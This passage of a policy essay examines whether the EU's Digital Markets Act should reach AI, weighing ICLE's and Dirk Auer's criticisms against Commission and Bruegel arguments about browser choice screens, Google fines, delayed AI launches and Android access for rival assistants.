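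Both sides can object that the DMA binds Google and leaves OpenAI free. Manne and Auer's argument points towards freeing Google, while Yaşar and her co-authors would bind OpenAI as well. To question mandatory data sharing, Manne and Auer cite a model by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright. In the model, sharing helps consumers when one company is far ahead, because it makes the weaker one more competitive, but hurts them when the companies are evenly matched, because they then compete less hard. This result supports Manne and Auer on chatbots if the leading ones are close to each other, but it supports the regulators on search, where Google is far ahead.

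### Rivalry or existing power?

In November 2026 Auer returned to the subject in "AI Is Picking the Locks on Europe's Gatekeeper Rules", writing that Big Tech is spending a fortune on "a future that competition regulators seem to think it already owns", and that investors are less sure. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just fallen by about 13% in a day, their worst drop on record, according to The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026).

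Alphabet's results partly support Auer. Revenue rose 25% to $127.6 billion, but earnings were $2.12 a share when analysts had expected about $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles to make money* (2026). EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) reported that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investments, more than the $42.3 billion in cash its operations generated. Alphabet might not need to spend so much if it felt sure of its position.

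However, a share price is a poor measure of competition. Investors will mark down a company that overspends whether or not it has strong rivals, and a company can lose money on a new product while using an old monopoly to distribute it. This matters for Google, because two US judges have found that it is an illegal monopolist, one in a case about search and the other in a case about advertising technology. Hendrix (2026) noted in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* that neither judge broke up the company.

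Google's progress with Gemini can be read in the same two ways. It may be the competition for OpenAI that Manne and Auer hoped for in 2024. But Google also controls Android, and most people carry only one phone. Bruegel's *How is the Digital Markets Act supporting AI innovation in Europe?* (2026) concludes that whoever controls a phone's operating system controls which AI services can compete. An assistant needs a gesture to open it, access to what is on the screen and permission to act inside apps, and on Android these depend on Google.

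Telling the two readings apart would require data on how often people choose Gemini when Google has not made it the default. The visitor counts that Manne and Auer used do not measure this. They leave out people who use AI within a search engine or a phone's own software, and they do not distinguish a deliberate choice from a preset one.

The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is also hard to interpret. ICLE takes it as evidence that barriers to entry are lower than expected, and adds that most of the large platforms are not serious competitors in foundation models, the large models on which many products depend. But the white paper also describes cloud computing as highly concentrated, and its notes list several deals between the newcomers and the large cloud companies. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which had already invested in Anthropic. In April CNBC reported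 that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, one of its competitors. Anthropic has also expanded a partnership with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom for several gigawatts of computing capacity.

How much power this gives the cloud companies over the newcomers depends largely on whether the newcomers can leave. OpenAI long relied on Microsoft and now works with Amazon too, so the cloud companies have to compete for its business. But there are only a few of them, and they profit when the developers grow. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% over the year, according to EconoTimes. AI developers could compete fiercely with each other while much of the profit went to the companies that supply their computing power. A critic could worry about this and still accept everything Manne and Auer say about data. In a passage Manne and Auer quote, the US Federal Trade Commission named computing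 power as well as data among the inputs that large companies control.

Authorities have begun to look beyond AI models. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that regulators in the United States and Europe are investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI supply chain. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the DMA, according to Financier Worldwide's *Competition regulation and enforcement trends in the EU’s digital economy*. Auer criticised this in "The DMA's Cloud-Cuckoo Land", writing that the Commission was testing how far the gatekeeper metaphor could stretch. Whether or not Auer is right, Teece's argument has much less force here, because companies have sold cloud computing for many years and duties on a cloud provider do not dictate how a chatbot should work.

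### AI agents as the new gateway

AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant, may soon provide a clearer test. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, fears that one or a few companies will control them. He was writing about *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), a report in which the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warns that agents could concentrate both market and political power.

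In its white paper, ICLE agrees that agents could become the way people reach shops, services and information. If someone asks an agent to find a hotel, for example, which hotels the agent mentions may matter more than how a search engine ranks them. ICLE and the Open Markets Institute disagree about who will own this route. As their papers' titles suggest, the Open Markets Institute expects the "same gatekeepers", while ICLE sees "new intermediaries". The agents that Colville lists as already on the mass market lend some support to both views, since they include Meta's Muse and Microsoft's Copilot but also Dots, from the newer company OpenAI.

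The 2024 argument about data also has a gap when applied to agents. Hagiu and Wright distinguish between what a service learns from all its users and what it learns about one user. Manne and Auer's evidence mainly concerns large collections of data from many people, which may well be worth less than regulators think. An agent, however, becomes more useful as it learns one person's contacts, habits and preferences. A competing agent would have to start without this small amount of data, even if its developer had plenty of data about everyone else.

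This could make people reluctant to switch agents unless they can take their history with them. The DMA requires gatekeepers to let users transfer their data, but that duty does not apply to a stand-alone agent from a company that is not a gatekeeper. Users of such an agent would have to rely on the more limited right to data portability in EU data-protection law. A rule that made histories easier to move would leave developers free to try different designs, so ICLE's worry about freezing an immature technology would apply less to it than to most of the DMA's duties.

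## What does he conclude from the Digital Markets Act, and does the record support him?

The DMA's duties have applied to the first gatekeepers since March 2024, long enough to give some idea of how such rules work in practice. Auer and ICLE think the law has done little for consumers and that its drafters neglected clarity, security and privacy. They also think enforcement has been slower than promised and that companies respond to the law by keeping products out of Europe.

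The last of these lessons is the one they apply most directly to AI. ICLE's *The Commission’s Seven Claims, Tested* warns that taking the DMA further into AI "would multiply the same regulatory uncertainty" that has already delayed launches. In *Written Testimony of Dirk Auer* (2025), Auer told a US congressional subcommittee that European consumers are losing access to the newest AI features. He also objects that the Commission's orders on AI assistants are vague and raise security concerns. The claim that the gains are small rests mostly on evidence from browsers, maps and app stores.

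### The Commission's own verdict

In its first review of the DMA, published in April 2026, the European Commission called the law "fit for purpose" and said it did not need revision. The accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) cautions that it is still early and that some effects are not yet visible. It reports that at some gatekeepers more than 45% of users, and in some cases as many as 90%, refuse to let the company combine their data across services.

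ICLE also lists evidence from the review about rivals' growth. Firefox doubled its daily iPhone users in Germany and France, and Opera's new iPhone users in the EU rose by 164%. The share of people who gave up while installing software from the games company Epic fell from 65% to 25%. Apple had received 102 requests for access to features of its devices and had released solutions for 22.

The Commission concluded that it could address AI with its existing powers to investigate markets and spell out duties. ICLE reports that the Commission also accepted that expanding the law to AI might be "premature". ICLE finds this inconsistent with the Commission's current action on AI assistants, but the two are compatible because the Commission can apply an existing duty on Android to assistants without adding AI to the list of core platform services.

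Auer replied that the Commission had written the rules, chosen the targets and then judged the results. "Unsurprisingly, the teacher is pleased with the pupil," he said in ICLE's *Commission’s DMA Review ‘Marks Its Own Homework’, Ignores Costs to Europeans* (2026). His criticism is fair, but ICLE isn't disinterested either, since it has received money from several of the companies concerned. It classed five of the Commission's seven claims as refuted. Its better objection is that the Commission relied on companies' own figures and did not estimate what would have happened without the law.

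### A surge or a ripple?

Auer wrote in "We Measured Europe's Browser Revolution" that the Commission was celebrating a "surge" in alternative browsers, but that browsing data suggested a "ripple", with most browsers about where they had been before.

The DMA requires phones to show a choice screen, which asks people to pick a browser instead of giving them Safari or Chrome by default. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) estimated the rule's effect on one browser, Firefox, by comparing its daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries from January 2022 to December 2025. They subtracted the change in the logarithm of daily users elsewhere from the change in the EU. From the fifteenth month after the rule took effect, the difference on iPhones was 0.758. Since *e*^0.758 is about 2.13, Firefox had 113% more users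 on iPhones in the EU than it would have had without the rule. The gain was 12% on Android and 26% across both systems. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Browser choice screens lifted Firefox usage in Europe, researchers find* that the researchers revised the estimates in November to 91% for iPhones and 13% for Android.

The method assumes that Firefox would have followed similar trends in both groups of countries without the DMA. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the seven researchers. Still, the pattern fits how Apple and Google introduced their screens. Apple showed its screen to existing iPhone users, whereas Google showed its own mainly on new Android devices and usually left Chrome pinned to the home screen even after the user chose another browser.

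Even a large gain for Firefox may change the market only slightly. Firefox averaged about 4.8 million daily users on phones in the EU over the four years, so a rise of about a quarter means roughly a million more, in a union of some 450 million people. The study also cannot show whether they came from Safari and Chrome or from other small browsers. Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, argues that people have misread an earlier study of Android choice screens as proof that such screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's share. Auer is therefore probably right about the size of the change, but the Firefox study is good evidence that the law caused some of it.

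Neither finding settles whether the market is contestable, meaning that a rival with a better product has a realistic chance of winning customers. A dominant browser might keep its share because people like it or because the choice screen is poorly designed. Its owner might also have improved it for fear of losing users, in which case the law would have worked without changing market shares. Firefox's growth shows that preset defaults had kept some people from switching, but not that browsers got better.

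Browser shares also don't reflect a technical limit on iPhones. Open Web Advocacy complains in *Europe Rallies for a Free and Competitive Web on iOS* (2026) that no browser maker has been able to move its existing EU users from Apple's browser engine, the software that displays web pages, to its own. Someone who leaves Safari for Firefox may therefore still depend on Apple for much of what the browser can do. The Commission has since said it is in talks to ensure that rivals "can effectively compete" with Safari, according to Open Web Advocacy's *Commission Responds, Declares Browser Competition a Digital Markets Act Priority* (2026).

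ICLE argues that the Commission can credit the Digital Markets Act if rivals grow, and blame the gatekeeper for obstructing them if they do not. The criticism is fair because the law has no clear measure of success, but that is also a reason to be careful about calling the law a failure.

### Maps and hotels

ICLE has firmer evidence of the Act's drawbacks in online search. Google removed its integrated maps from European search results to comply with the ban on favouring its own services. ICLE cites a study by the economists Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi, who found that searches for mapping services then rose by 21%, without a comparable increase in traffic to Google's rivals. Akesson and colleagues also cite the study as showing little gain for rivals. The change made Google's search less convenient, although an extra search takes only a few seconds.

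ICLE also cites research by Pablo Delgado, who found that direct hotel bookings through Google's hotel advertisements fell by about 30%. Much of the business went to intermediaries such as Booking.com, which is also a gatekeeper. That is a poor result for a law meant to help businesses that depend on large platforms, though the figure does not show whether travellers paid more. ICLE's largest number is an estimate of up to €114 billion in lost revenue across European service industries. It does not measure harm to consumers, since some of what one company loses may go to another.

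Other critics of the law's results disagree about the remedy. ECIPE (2025), a think tank that would prefer to repeal the DMA, argues that consumers face more friction and still see no meaningful alternatives. Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung* that a study for the Commission found European digital laws have not brought the problems of online advertising under control. Someone could read that finding as a case for stronger rules.

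### Vague duties and slow enforcement

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers direct users to offers outside its app store. It also credited Google with "substantial progress". In ICLE's *EU’s €890 Million Google Fines Double Down on the DMA’s Failures* (2026), Auer said this captured the problem, because companies often learn what the law requires only after the Commission decides they have broken it.

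Specification proceedings, in which the Commission spells out a particular gatekeeper's Article 6 duties, are a partial solution. In 2025 ICLE thought the Commission should use them systematically. A year later it complained that they were turning the Commission from a competition enforcer into a designer of systems. The two views are in tension, though both are reasonable, since a detailed order gives a company more certainty but less freedom.

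ICLE's examples of neglected security risks also vary in strength. Some businesses used the DMA to request access to the part of the iPhone's software that compiles web code as it runs, which security specialists consider dangerous to open. Those requests do not show what access the Commission grants. Auer also cites Google's figure that malware is about 50 times as common outside its app store. That figure covers everything outside the store, so it does not measure the risk of a well-run alternative.

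The criticism that DMA enforcement is slow should be weighed against the Commission's record under ordinary competition law, where it took seven years to decide the Google Shopping case. Under the DMA, it found Meta in breach 13 months after the duties began to apply and fined Google after 28 months. Both decisions came later than supporters of the supposedly self-executing rules had promised, but much faster than Google Shopping. This comparison somewhat overstates the DMA's advantage, because the Commission had already worked out much of its thinking about self-preferencing in the earlier case. Enforcement under ordinary law can also be quick, as the WhatsApp order showed, but only through the interim measures that Auer opposes.

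### Why Europeans do not have the new Siri

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, would not arrive in the EU with that year's iPhone and iPad software, and it blamed the DMA. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, Scott Morton (2026), an economist at the think tank Bruegel, writes that the Commission had reportedly told Apple it could offer the new Siri only if it gave rival assistants comparable access to the iPhone. Apple often argues that opening its system to other companies would harm users' privacy and security. Scott Morton describes the delay as Apple's choice.

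In July the EU's General Court dismissed three challenges by Apple to its gatekeeper status. Apple still had no timeline for launching Siri AI in the EU, according to ICLE's *Dirk Auer Quoted in Meme Burn on EU AI Regulation*.

The delay supports Auer's claim that companies withhold products, but it doesn't show who is to blame. Apple would presumably have launched Siri AI without the DMA, and it could also have launched it by sharing access, so the delay required both the rule and Apple's refusal. Apple may consider the security risk too great, or it may want to keep an advantage over other assistants and turn its customers against the law. Scott Morton expects that Apple could lose customers by holding out, because Android phones would offer a better choice of assistants.

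The DMA is only one possible cause of the delay for some other products on Auer's list. Google planned to launch Bard, since renamed Gemini, in the EU in June 2023, but questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator delayed it until July. No DMA duty applied to Google until March 2024.

The length of a delay also does not measure what consumers lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is worth €2 a month to each of 100 million people and arrives six months late. The loss is €1.2 billion if they have no substitute, but only €300 million if apps they can already install provide three quarters of the benefit. A full account would also subtract any later gain from having more assistants to choose from. ICLE cites studies of the costs for maps and hotels, but for the delayed launches it lists products and gives no such estimate.

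### Opening Android to other assistants

On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued two specification decisions against Google. One requires the company to give rival AI assistants access to Android functions free of charge and on terms as effective as those Gemini enjoys. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that the Commission kept 12 of the 13 functions in its April draft. They cover each step in using an assistant:

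| Step | What rival assistants can use | Functions that require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Calling up the assistant | A long press on the home button or navigation handle; a spoken wake word | None |
| Understanding the situation | Data that apps store on the phone; context-aware help; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Stored app data and context-aware help |
| Acting for the user | Tasks inside apps; control of apps by imitating the user; changes to system settings | All |
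| Using resources | Information from other services; Android's built-in AI models; the rival's own models on the phone; running in the background | None |

Google, or a body it approves, will certify the assistants that may use the five restricted functions. According to Wolters Kluwer, most of the duties apply from August 2027 and the one on wake words from August 2028. ICLE gives July 2027 as the starting date.

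The other decision covers search data. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) recounts that Google already had to share such data under the DMA, but its attempts fell short of what the Commission expected. From January 2027, Google must license anonymised data to rival search engines and AI chatbots. The data will be at least a week old and will leave out rare or revealing queries. Recipients must pass an independent audit before receiving it and another every year. DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine, asks who will check Google's self-reported cost figures, according to Rijo's *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (2026).

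Rivals had made little use of Google's earlier dataset. ICLE takes this as a sign that lack of data was not holding them back. But it also reports rivals' estimate that only 1–2% of the dataset was useful, which would explain the low demand just as well.

### Fort Knox and the checkbox

In ICLE's *Europe's Privacy Paradox*, Auer contrasts the two decisions. He argues that audits and secure processing protect anonymous search queries, while an assistant can read a named person's messages, listen through the microphone and control other apps after little more than a tap on a consent screen. He adds that the DMA's internal logic can explain this difference, but that it is hard to justify by its consequences.

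The certification scheme addresses part of this objection. An assistant will need a certificate to read stored app data or operate other apps, but not to receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen. Auer's complaint still applies to that live input.

Consent also explains some of the difference, because someone who installs an assistant has chosen the company that receives their data, while people whose searches appear in Google's dataset have not. Scott Morton similarly argues, about Siri, that people are actively asking for a product that can read their email. But the people who wrote those emails have not agreed to this, and consent does not stop a criminal from tricking an assistant into making a payment.

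Auer blames the Commission more than the law for the Android decision. In ICLE's *EU’s Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026), he points out that the DMA allows "strictly necessary and proportionate" security measures and objects that the Commission demands proof of harm before Google can impose them. Wolters Kluwer's analysis suggests that the Commission has become more flexible. It had told Apple that a gatekeeper could not decide which companies deserved access, but it now lets Google set certification criteria and suspend an assistant if Google has evidence that the assistant could harm users. If Auer is right that the problem is how the Commission interprets the law, the Commission could fix it through better enforcement, without exempting AI.

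### Does access to the phone decide who wins?

Scott Morton supports the Android decision because Google reserves some phone functions for its own assistant and most people carry only one phone. Android listens for "Hey Google" on a dedicated chip that other assistants could not use. It also let only the default assistant search the data that apps store on the phone. A rival that lacks such functions will be less useful than Gemini even if its model is better. She fears that the resulting data-network effect could tip the market in Google's favour. She thinks Google won search in much the same way, by paying to be the default.

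She also worries about the iPhone, because Apple has agreed to base its new AI models on Google's. The agreement could give Google an advantage on both main phone systems, and she wants a separate investigation of it.

Auer replies that Google is the challenger. He says that ChatGPT accounts for roughly 70% of chatbot use in the EU, and that Gemini's main advantage is its integration with Google's other services. He argues that forcing Google to share that advantage would help companies that "never needed one".

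ChatGPT's lead shows that a chatbot can succeed without special access to Android. It is weaker evidence about assistants that book a table or answer messages, because they have to work inside other apps. Scott Morton's argument is therefore stronger for AI agents than for chatbots. But she was writing about the April draft, and the final decision may open the market less than she hoped. The five restricted functions are among the most valuable to a rival, and Google will judge whether a competitor meets loose conditions such as having "advanced reasoning capabilities".

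### From mature platforms to foundation models

Auer argues more broadly that European rules slow innovation. In his testimony he points out that Europe has no equivalent of Google, Apple or Amazon, and that most of its productivity gap with the United States comes from the technology sector. But the gap widened over two decades, and the DMA's duties have applied for less than three years. Auer also argues that Europe regulates heavily partly because it has so few technology companies of its own. If so, heavy regulation and weak innovation would appear together even if the rules did no damage.

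ICLE has better evidence about the EU's data-protection regulation. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that it reduced venture investment, especially in newer companies. But that regulation binds start-ups directly, while the DMA binds seven very large firms and is supposed to help start-ups reach their customers.

Scott Morton expects the Android decision to encourage innovation, because investors will know that a new assistant can reach European phones. She also predicts that founders will move to Europe. That seems doubtful, because a Californian company that serves European users would get the same access.

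Some of Auer's lessons apply to AI better than others. Browsers are a weak guide to how much people would gain from a choice of assistants, since most browsers do much the same thing and people have had years to form habits. Vagueness is likely to be a bigger problem in AI, where officials would have to describe products that are still changing. The lesson about companies withholding products is the easiest to extend, because those products include AI features, though the companies withheld them to avoid sharing their phones or platforms.

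None of this is direct evidence about duties on foundation models. The Android decision regulates a mature operating system, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from it without having to change how they train or release models. The decision will, however, test Auer's prediction that Google may respond by delaying or weakening Gemini in Europe.
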